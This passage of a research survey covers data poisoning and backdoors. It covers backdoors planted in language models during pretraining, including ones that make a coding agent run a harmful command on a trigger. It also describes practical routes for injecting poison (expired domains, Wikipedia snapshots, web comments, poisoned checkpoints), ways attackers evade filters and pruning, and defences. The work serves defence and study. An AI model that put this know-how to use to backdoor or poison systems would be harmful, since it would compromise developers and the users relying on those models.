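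For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained models without poison, and these never produced the payload. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger. They also did about as well as the clean models on tests of general ability, so, as in *BadNets*, testing accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

The poison worked much better when it described the link between trigger and payload in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact, than when it showed conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger. The results in the table come from the prose documents. When the poison consisted of conversations, the attack succeeded on 3.2% of prompts for the largest model with the ordinary trigger, again counting a success in any of 32 tries. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a pattern of response but does not correct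 what the model has learned as knowledge. Prose is also harder to filter out than transcripts in a recognisable format.

### Comparing the two experiments

Souly and colleagues increased the clean data along with the size of the model. A larger model may learn more from each poisoned document, while the extra clean text might weaken the poison, and these two effects could cancel out. They also trained models of the same size on half and twice as much clean text and still found little difference. This helps to separate the two effects, but they did it only for the two smaller model sizes.

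Hu and colleagues instead gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, including the same amount of poison, so the increase in success cannot come from extra data. But this meant that smaller models trained on far more tokens for their size, from about 167 per parameter for the smallest model down to 25 for the largest.

Hu and colleagues also used more than 200 times as much poison in their main experiments, about 100 million tokens compared with the 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. They then lowered the rate to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, for the largest model and the rare trigger. The agent still produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and on 0.07% of single tries. A similar amount of poison can therefore reliably cause gibberish before post-training but only rarely cause a harmful command after it. Since the payload, the trigger,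 the style of poison and the later training all differed, the comparison does not show which of them matters most.

Document counts can also mislead, because documents differ in length. Those 500,000 tokens made up 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each, while the documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five further runs, with corpora sized to fit each model, and the payload never appeared after post-training. These 250 documents contained only about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as much poison as 250 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, so this does not contradict the earlier result.

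Chance also has a large effect at low poisoning rates, where Hu and colleagues trained only one model for each setting. For the largest model, the attack succeeded on 0.8% of prompts at a rate of 0.01%, but on 1.4% at a rate of 0.0005%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, 10 million of them poisoned, reached 20.8% with the rare trigger. Models of that size trained on the larger corpus with ten times as many poisoned tokens had averaged 4.0%, a difference that neither the number nor the percentage of poisoned tokens predicts.

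Neither study shows what would happen in a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The largest models in the two studies had 13 billion and 4 billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger. Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe at that scale, but they are extrapolating from a trend across three small models. Souly and colleagues tested a twentyfold range of model sizes with very simple payloads. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats their result as making poisoning more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command, so they leave open whether poison could teach an agent to adapt its attack to the computer it is running on. They also note that many developers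 now add a stage of training on high-quality data after pretraining, and that nobody knows how that stage would affect the poison.

### How poison could reach the training data

In these experiments, the researchers added poisoned data directly to the corpus, but an outside attacker would need a way to get it there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two.

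The first attack uses expired web addresses. Many large image collections are only lists of addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a website's registration lapses, anyone can buy its domain name and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought several lapsed domain names, returned only error messages, and recorded the requests. Over about six months, an attacker could have exploited more than 800 downloads of the datasets.

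The attacker cannot change the captions in the list but can succeed without doing so. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a model on it. They did this for ten target classes, and in 60% of cases the model assigned a chosen image to the attacker's class.

They found no evidence that anyone had used this method. Six of the datasets now include a digital fingerprint of each image so users can reject any image that has changed, but this also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images from one older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest.

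The other method targets Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia takes on a predictable schedule. If a malicious edit is live when the snapshot reaches the article, it stays in the snapshot even after an editor reverts it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could get changes into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. They think an attacker is unlikely to reach this share in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusers.

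Wikipedia is a small part of the text that modern language models train on. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at public comments on other people's web pages. They used Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in many training corpora, and estimated the chance that a comment on a random page would survive each step:

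- 3.4% of pages have a comment section;
- 71.9% of comments are still there after software has extracted the text from the page;
- 5.5% of the resulting documents pass the filters for length, repetition, language and quality.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At 0.13%, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 random pages to get poison into 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. However, they simulated the comments instead of posting them on live sites, so the estimate leaves out some of the protections websites use against automated posting. It also covers only one set of filters.

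The result of Souly and colleagues supports this attack less than the matching number of documents suggests. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 pages would contain about 12,500 poisoned tokens, some 3% of what they used. An attacker could write longer comments or post more of them, but nobody has shown that 250 short comments can create a backdoor.

Whether poison reaches the training data also depends on its type. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the tests by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in ordinary prose. Online advertisements did not work as a route, because the plain text that developers extract from web pages leaves them out.

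Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, with no trigger. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. The larger models kept less of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor. The experiments differ too much to show why the results disagree, but a trigger may protect poison from later training because clean examples rarely contain the trigger.

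Developers who build on other people's datasets or models face a more direct risk. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can cause coding agents to run malicious code. An attacker who publishes a checkpoint does not need to get past filters on web data and can test the backdoor before the victim receives the model, like the dishonest trainer in *BadNets*.

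## Defences against poisoned training data

Developers can check and filter the data before training, limit how much any example can affect the model during training, or look for a backdoor after training and try to remove it. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences the same way. Filters take little compute but are often easy to evade. Some methods used during training come with proofs, but the proofs usually cover only a few poisoned examples or require many models.

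### Filtering the data

Provenance checks establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it since. For example, some image collections now include digital fingerprints, which reveal whether an image has changed since the collection was published. However, an image that was poisoned before publication still has a valid fingerprint.

Developers therefore also examine the data itself, often by looking for outliers. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters on linear classifiers. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of every class, but they measured "unusual" differently:

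- distance from the average of the class;
- distance from that average along the line between the two class averages;
- loss under a model trained on all the data;
- distance from the main directions in which the data vary;
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour.

Koh and colleagues found that none of the earlier attacks they tried got past these filters, so they designed new attacks. One method is to place the poisoned examples close together. Six examples in almost the same place each have five near neighbours, however far they are from everything else. The model is also more likely to fit a tight cluster, which lowers the loss of every example in it. Clustering doesn't help against the filters based on class averages, because a small amount of poison barely moves an average. Against those filters, the attacker searches for the most damaging positions within the cut-off.

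Clustering the poisoned points does not necessarily weaken an attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class linear model and a fixed filter of a common kind, two distinct poisoned points repeated many times can have any effect that a more varied set can. The attacker can add a little random noise so that the copies are not identical.

An attacker who added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five filters the developer used to remove the poison. The attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, and the models were all linear.

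Text filters have similar problems. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. The data contained 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones. Most configurations found no poisoned examples. The best one missed most of them and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect detection.

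In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data to give language models a hidden preference for a chosen subject, although the individual examples looked harmless. They tested eleven defences on the data, including a filter run by another language model that had a full description of the attack, and a method that rewrote every answer. Simpler filters had stopped older attacks, but none of the eleven defences consistently stopped this one.

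However, most of these experiments poisoned the whole dataset, which few attackers could do. Success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Extra clean data should therefore weaken this attack, although it did little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied.

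### Cleaning from a few verified examples

A filter can also start from examples whose status the developer knows. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used only 22 verified images from a poisoned copy of CIFAR-10: two clean images from each class and two confirmed poisons. That is too few to train a classifier on, so they trained a network on a different image collection to place similar images close together. Each verified image then gets a weight that depends on its similarity to the image under test:

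weight = e^(τ · similarity)

The method removes the image if the two poisons account for at least half of the total weight. Suppose τ is 13 and the image's similarity to each of the 20 clean images is 0.5. If its similarity to each poison is 0.9, the poisons have 95% of the weight and the method removes the image. If its similarity to each poison is 0.6, they have 27% and the image stays.

Han and colleagues tested the method against three attacks that each change one prediction, using 500 poisoned images per attack. It found at least 480 of them on average, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Without a defence, gradient matching had succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials. The method removed 769 to 995 images in total, of which between a third and a half were clean.

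The defence did less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found about half the poison and reduced attack success from 30% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rates of four backdoor attacks from 90–94% to 13–46%. Han and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, but they suggest one in which the attacker makes the poisons less similar to each other, so that knowing two of them would help little in finding the rest.

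The developer must also first find two poisons. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 random images to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. At that rate, an inspector would have to check over 1,400 images.

Activation clustering, an older filter, needs no verified examples. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, divides the examples in each class into two groups by the values they produce in the last hidden layer, and discards the smaller group. In the same tests, it reduced the success of one backdoor attack from 91% to 4%. Against another, in which the attacker carefully selects the images to poison, success fell only from 90% to 89%.

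### Limiting the influence of single examples

If some poisoned examples get through the filters, the developer can still limit their effect during training, for example by capping the length of each example's gradient. With a cap of 1, a gradient of length 10 is scaled down to length 1, so in a batch of 32 that example can move the average gradient by at most 1/32. But the effects of many poisoned examples can still add up if their gradients point in the same direction.

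Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, also reduces the effect of single examples. But Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation can make a linear model easier to poison. An example stops affecting an SVM once the SVM fits it with enough margin. A heavily regularised SVM may never fit the poisoned examples that well, so they all continue to affect it.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) describes EPIC, which repeatedly groups examples by their gradients during training and drops the isolated ones. In one test by Han and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of the gradient matching attack from 95% to 5%. But it discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 images, including only about 60 of the 500 poisons, so the poison rate in the remaining data rose from 1% to about 1.5%. Those 60 poisons may have done most of the harm, as the method assumes, or the change in training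 may have disrupted the attack in some other way. Han and colleagues' own method also reduced the attack's success rate to 5%, but removed only about 900 images.

EPIC relies on harmful examples being isolated, much like the filters that Koh and colleagues defeated with clusters of poisoned examples. Han and colleagues did not test whether such clusters would also defeat EPIC.

### Partition certificates

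Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the influence of each example in a way that allows a proof:

1. A fixed rule assigns every training example to one of k parts. The rule uses only the example itself, such as the sum of its pixel values, so an attacker cannot move one example by changing another.
2. The developer trains a separate network on each part, with a fixed order of examples and a fixed random seed.
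3. Every network votes on a new image, and the class with the most votes wins.
4. The size of the lead shows how many changes to the training data the result can survive.

Suppose 250 networks vote on a photograph: 150 for "frog", 60 for "cat" and 40 for other classes. Adding or removing one training example changes one part of the training data, and so at most one network. At worst, that network switches from "frog" to "cat", which makes the vote 149 to 61 and shrinks the lead by two. After 44 such changes "frog" still leads by 106 to 104, and after 45 the vote is tied at 105. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class listed earlier, and CIFAR-10 lists "cat" before "frog". An attacker therefore needs at least 45 changes, so the certificate covers 44.

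Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because the altered image may move to a different part. The certificate in this example therefore covers 22 altered images.

The developer can compute the certificate without clean data. If the training set already contains 44 poisoned examples, removing them could not change the answer, so training on clean data would also have given "frog". *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool networks trained on clean data.

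The difficulty is that a certificate can never exceed half the number of networks, while more networks means less data for each. Levine and Feizi's results for CIFAR-10 show the effect:

| Networks | Training images for each | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived by at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
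| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Nine changes cover only four altered images, whereas the attacks that Han and colleagues tested altered 500. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn, and with 3,000 networks, each trained on about 20 digits, the vote was right 93.4% of the time. For half the test images, the vote withstood 509 changes to the training data.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each example to train several networks. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned examples, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of examples the best learner needs. If that is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and most further progress must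 come from networks that learn from fewer examples.

This drawback comes partly from assuming that one changed example can flip a network's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many changed labels each network can withstand. Suppose ten networks vote 8 to 2. Under the standard assumption, three changed labels could produce a tie. If flipping each network takes 50 changed labels, a tie takes 150. With 10 networks, half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images were still classified correctly after 219 labels were changed, compared with 173 for 1,000 networks. This certificate covers only changed labels, so it gives no protection against clean-label poison. It is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, which the calculation handles through the neural tangent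 kernel.

### Certificates for language models

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models trained on either small or large corpora, so a guarantee stated as a percentage of the training data can mislead. A defence that withstood poison rates up to 0.001% would have covered the attack on their largest corpus but not on their smallest, while a partition certificate for 250 added documents would cover both.

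Such a certificate requires a lead of 501 votes, and so at least 501 models. If the largest corpus, of 260 billion tokens, were split among 501 models, each would get about 520 million tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues trained on the whole corpus. Giving every model its own full-sized corpus would take 501 times as much text and computing. Either way, every answer requires running all 501 models.

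Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, avoided most of this computation by starting from a single pretrained model with a billion parameters. They divided 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing a software tool into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. The median certificate was 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. However, the certificate holds only if the pretrained model is not poisoned, because poison from pretraining would be in all 500 copies. Running the copies one after another on a single processor also increased the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds.

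In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data that teaches a model which answers people prefer. That is far more than a vote of 20 models can certify against, but the vote still reduced attack success in the worst case from 48.9% to 5.7%. They used an existing attack that was not designed to defeat a vote.

### Exact certificates

A partition certificate gives a lower bound on the number of changes an attacker needs, and the true number may be much higher. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) calculate the exact worst case for one model with ordinary training. They write the attack, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. For each training example, a binary variable records whether the attacker changes it. Other variables hold the model's parameters after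 each step, and equations make each step follow gradient descent.

A solver then searches for the most damaging attack. It tracks the damage done by the worst attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. If the two values become equal, the solver has found the exact worst case. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate, though it may be loose.

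The models are tiny, each with a single linear layer and at most ten inputs, and the three training sets contain 80, 100 and 320 examples. With 100 examples and a one-hour limit, the solver could prove the exact worst case only for five or fewer changed labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion to choose six. The certificate also holds only for one random seed and one order of the data. Sosnin and colleagues present the method as a way to study optimal attacks and to find where looser certificates lose precision.

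### Finding and removing a backdoor

A developer who downloads a trained model cannot filter its training data, but can search the model for triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises a scanner from Microsoft that relies on language models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce some of its training text, looks for strings that recur, and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and attention. In tests on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of 41 that had been backdoored to give a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be around 20%.

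The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. An attacker could also train the model to ignore strings that almost match the trigger, so that near misses don't help guide the search. But some searches don't need the backdoor to activate. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was based on the word "deployment". The search ranked "deploy" and similar phrases highest, although none of them activated the backdoor. A person would still have to work out the exact trigger. In theory, it is also possible to construct backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

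Pruning doesn't require the defender to know the trigger. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and removes the neurons that hardly respond, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. In 2018 Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg combined pruning with a short period of retraining on clean data. In some cases this reduced attack success to 0%, with a drop of only 0.4% in accuracy on clean inputs. They also showed how an attacker can defeat pruning without retraining. The attacker prunes the network first, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then puts the inactive neurons back as decoys, so that the defender removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor in place.

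Retraining alone is less reliable. Attackers can try to make a poison survive further training or a defence, for instance by writing it as ordinary prose, as Hu and colleagues did. Fendley and colleagues call this ability to survive "persistence". A more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the values inside the network to provoke the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. According to the *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

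### Evidence from pretraining

Most results for filtering and voting defences on images come from small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. Researchers have tested far fewer defences against poison introduced during language-model pretraining. Graf and colleagues tested filtering and rewriting, and Souly and colleagues tested further training on clean data, but neither group tested an attacker who adapts to the defence.

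Two studies examined Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model in which a Latin phrase makes an English text continue in French. Simple classifiers applied to the model's middle and later layers still identified the language as English, so a defence that checked those layers for French would have missed the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some internal features respond to the trigger but are not useful for controlling the backdoor, while other features are. A developer who finds where a model detects a trigger may therefore still have to look elsewhere to disable the backdoor.

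## What happens when adversarial inputs and poisoning are combined

Researchers usually test a defence against either altered inputs or poisoned training data, but an attacker may use both. Pang and colleagues objected that the field had studied the two attacks separately, and built a joint attack that changes the input less than an adversarial example alone and damages the model less than poisoning alone. Other researchers have used one attack to produce or strengthen the other. Some of their results show that a defence against one attack can fail against the other, or even make the other more effective.

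### One problem with two limits

In the joint attack, the attacker wants each target image x to receive a wrong label t. The attacker may add a perturbation δ to the image and may also replace the model's parameters θ with new ones, θ′:

minimise over θ′: the mean over target images of [ the smallest L(f(x + δ; θ′), t) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ], subject to D(θ′) ≤ s

D(θ′) is the average change in the network's outputs on other images, and s is the largest change the attacker will risk. A single attacker here adjusts both the image and the model to lower the same loss, whereas adversarial training has two opposed sides.

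More familiar attacks are special cases:

- If s is 0, the attacker can change only the image, and the result is an ordinary adversarial example.
- If ε is 0, the attacker can change only the model, and the result is a poisoned model that misclassifies chosen, unaltered images.
- If the attacker may change both but must use the same δ and the same label t for every target, δ is a trigger and the result is a backdoor.

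Nobody can solve the joint problem exactly for a deep network, so Pang and colleagues alternate between its two halves. For one target image, the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker starts with the clean image and the clean model.
2. The attacker keeps the model fixed and uses PGD to make the image more likely to receive the label t.
3. The attacker keeps the new image fixed and retrains the model on the original training data plus copies of that image with the label t.
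4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the results settle, which usually takes fewer than 20 rounds.

### What the joint attack gains

Pang and colleagues tested the attack on four image collections, including photographs of skin lesions that a network sorts into seven diagnoses. They attacked 1,000 test images from each collection and used the rest to measure the damage to the model. They expressed the perturbation of the input and the damage to the model as fractions of those in the corresponding single attack. An input perturbation of 0.2, for example, is a fifth of what an attack on the input alone would need.

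With image distortion and damage to the model set at 0.2, the network's average confidence in the attacker's label for the skin lesions was about 0.25 when the attacker changed only the image and about 0.4 when the attacker changed only the model. Changing both raised it above 0.8. The damage to the model would be hard to notice, because accuracy on other lesions would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points, a fifth of the 1.6-point drop caused by reaching a confidence of 0.9 through changes to the model alone.

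Pang and colleagues conclude that the two attacks amplify each other. These numbers are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because the joint attack uses both allowances and each single attack uses only one. The attacks' effects on probability also cannot simply be added. Suppose there are two possible labels and the attacker's label starts with a probability of 1%. Raising it to 25% takes a shift of 3.5 in the difference between the two logits, and raising it to 40% instead takes 4.2. Adding the two shifts would bring the probability to 96% without any amplification. A better comparison would test a separately poisoned model on an image with a separately made perturbation.

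The trade-off between perturbing the input and damaging the model's other predictions is stronger evidence. On traffic signs, with the required confidence fixed at 0.9, increasing the input perturbation from 0 to 0.05 cut the damage to other predictions by more than 48%.

Pang and colleagues give a geometric explanation. To capture an unaltered image, a poisoned model must push the boundary between two classes outwards until it reaches the image. Every other input inside this bulge changes class as well. If the attacker moves the image part of the way towards the boundary, the bulge can be shallower, and in many dimensions its volume shrinks much faster than its height. For a shallow spherical bulge in 50 dimensions, moving the image a tenth of the way reduces the volume by about 93%:

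0.9^25.5 ≈ 0.07

Real boundaries are not spheres, so this explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

The trade-off also lets an attacker choose which kind of detector is more likely to catch the attack. On a 20-class subset of ImageNet, increasing the input perturbation from 0 to 0.35 raised the detection rate of a method that detects unusual inputs from 17% to 53%, and lowered the rate of one that detects unusual models from 63% to 44%.

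Adversarial training of the poisoned skin-lesion model did not remove the attack. After it, ordinary PGD succeeded less than 40% of the time, but the images made together with the model still succeeded nearly 80% of the time. A developer who tested the retrained model only with PGD would therefore have greatly underestimated its vulnerability. Pang and colleagues describe the perturbations in the jointly made images as two orders of magnitude smaller than PGD's, though the limits they list, 0.001 and 0.03, differ by a factor of 30.

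Joint optimisation improved backdoors too. TrojanNN, an earlier attack, designs its trigger before retraining the model, so the trigger may no longer suit the retrained model. Pang and colleagues optimised the two together, which raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 by 36 percentage points for a trigger of the same size and transparency. They could also make the backdoor harder for two detectors to find, and combining the detectors improved detection only slightly.

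This attacker has much more power than a data poisoner. Pang and colleagues assume that the attacker builds the model and gets a victim to use it, for example by publishing it as a pretrained network. Although step 3 uses ordinary training data, the attacker chooses the starting parameters, decides when to stop training and sees the finished model before making the final image. Someone who only posts poisoned images on the web can do none of this. The results therefore apply to dishonest suppliers of models and do not show that an outside poisoner could achieve the same gains.

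### Adversarial examples as training data

An attacker who controls only data can combine the two attacks by using adversarial examples as poison. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a network on clean images and froze its parameters. They used 250 steps of PGD against this network to change each training image by up to 8/255, kept the original labels, and trained new networks on the results. Using a frozen network avoids the two-level problem of poisoning, because the attacker doesn't have to work out how training on the poison will change the network.

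On CIFAR-10, the new network's accuracy on clean test images was 6.25%, compared with 94.56% for a network trained on clean data. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only to 90.52%, and error-minimising noise, which was designed for poisoning, lowered it to 19.85%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 36.63% when PGD could push an image towards any wrong class, and to 1.45% when PGD pushed all the images of a class towards the same wrong class.

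An accuracy of 6.25% is worse than guessing, so the network must have learned something misleading. Fowl and colleagues explain this with the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. If PGD pushes pictures of dogs towards "cat", the altered pictures contain fragile cat features but keep the label "dog". A network trained on them learns that cat features indicate a dog, and classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs.

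Two further results support this account. The network classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly but only 6.16% of their clean versions, so the clean images acted as adversarial examples for it. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled each poisoned image with the target class used in its PGD attack, accuracy on clean test images rose to 75.69%.

The attack works only if nearly all the relevant data is poisoned. A network trained on 20% clean and 80% poisoned images reached 88.23% accuracy, compared with 87.90% on the clean images alone, so adding the poisoned images made little difference. The method is therefore better suited to protecting one's own photographs than to sabotaging someone else's model. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%.

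Adversarial training is an effective defence. It restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 83.01%, while none of the six other defences that Fowl and colleagues tried got above 25%. It works because each clean image lies within 8/255 of its poisoned version, so a network that learns to give the same answer everywhere within that distance of the poisoned image also learns the right answer for the clean one. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that adversarial training still weakens this whole family of attacks, including newer ones.

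### Wrong labels and later attacks

Poisoned data could also make a model easier to fool later without reducing its accuracy on clean inputs. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) studies classifiers that fit every training label, including wrong ones. Such a classifier can still do well on new images if each wrong label affects only a small region. But if it has learned to label one picture of a frog as a truck, that picture is an adversarial example for every frog image within ε of it. With enough data, randomly mislabelled examples will lie close to a large share of all inputs.

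The theorem uses the number N of regions with radius ε/2 that are needed to cover all possible inputs. Let η be the share of labels that are wrong, m the number of training examples and p a small probability of failure. If

m ≥ (8N/η) · ln(2N/p)

then, with probability at least 1 − p, at least a quarter of inputs have an adversarial example within ε. This holds for every classifier that fits all the labels, however the developer trained it. For example, with 100 regions, 1% wrong labels and a 5% chance of failure, about 660,000 examples are enough.

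For images, N is far too large for the theorem to apply directly. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that it would require about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples for handwritten digits with ε = 0.2, although experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also prove that the bound cannot be improved much without further assumptions, because some classifier could confine each wrong label to a tiny region. Real networks apparently do not do this, and Paleka and Sanyal suspect that the networks' bias towards smooth, simple boundaries spreads each error over a wider region.

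Random label errors cause at least half as much adversarial vulnerability as the worst errors a poisoner could choose with the same share of wrong labels, provided that the random case has twice the perturbation budget and somewhat more training data. So a poisoner may gain less from choosing labels carefully than in attacks that aim to lower accuracy, where one well-designed image can do great damage to a small support vector machine. But doubling the budget is a large concession, since a network that resists changes of 8/255 may fail badly at 16/255.

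Human labelling mistakes seem to do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled about 9% of the images. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the correct labels, while networks trained with the same share of random errors were clearly less robust. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others nearby.

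### Poison that shrinks certificates

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, designed poison that shrinks the certified radius from randomized smoothing for one class. Their attacker changes training images of that class by at most 0.03 per colour value and leaves the labels alone. The attack is another two-level problem:

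victim: choose θ to minimise the loss used in robust training

attacker: choose the image changes to minimise the average certified radius of the target class

For example, suppose a classifier separates two equally large classes, whose averages are −1 and +1 on a line, by drawing a boundary halfway between them. A point at −1 then has a certified radius of 1. If an attacker moves all the training examples of the negative class 0.5 to the left, the boundary moves to −0.25, and the certified radius of a clean point at −1 falls to 0.75. The poisoning makes the classes easier to separate in training but leaves clean members of the negative class closer to the boundary.

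On CIFAR-10, Mehra and colleagues attacked the class "ship" under three kinds of robust training, all using smoothing with a noise level of 0.25. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of ship images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius above zero.

| How the victim trains | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Certified accuracy, clean data | Certified accuracy, poisoned data |
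|---|---|---|---|---|
| On noisy images | 0.52 | 0.06 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| On adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier (SmoothAdv) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 78.8% | 55.8% |
| With a loss that rewards a larger radius (MACER) | 0.59 | 0.38 | 83.8% | 72.4% |

The certified radii are still correct for the poisoned classifier, which is easier to fool. A developer who had an earlier model for comparison could notice the drop in radius by computing the radii of some clean, correctly labelled ship images. Averaging over all ten classes would partly hide the drop.

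### When a defence against one attack helps the other

Mehra and colleagues also tested poison designed for a victim who uses ordinary training. It lowered that victim's accuracy on the target class from 92.7% to 0.4%, but only from 88.8% to 88.4% when the victim trained on noisy images. Robust training therefore stopped poison designed for ordinary training, but not poison designed for robust training. Adaptive attacks revealed the same pattern in defences against adversarial examples.

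Training a network to resist adversarial examples may make it more vulnerable to backdoors. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found this trade-off in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, and according to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), several other experimental studies generally agree. The latter paper also notes that a model's owners can use a backdoor as a watermark to prove the model is theirs, so a backdoor that is hard to remove is not always bad for them.

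This does not contradict the result of Fowl and colleagues, because the settings differ in several ways:

- **Size of the change.** The perturbations that Fowl and colleagues used stayed within 8/255, the kind of change that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. A visible trigger can turn a black pixel white, and no change of 8/255 can undo that.
- **Images at test time.** Fowl and colleagues tested on clean images. A backdoor attacker adds the trigger to the test image as well.
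- **Measure of success.** Fowl and colleagues measured overall accuracy, while backdoor studies measure how often the trigger works.

The effect also depends on the labels. According to the summary of reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, the finding is narrower than the title suggests: robust networks are more likely to learn triggers that appear on correctly labelled images of the attacker's target class, because they rely on different features from ordinary networks. Suppose the attacker adds a white square to some pictures of dogs and keeps the label "dog". An ordinary network can recognise these dogs by fragile patterns in the fur without relying much on the square. Adversarial training makes those patterns less useful, but the square remains a reliable sign of a dog.

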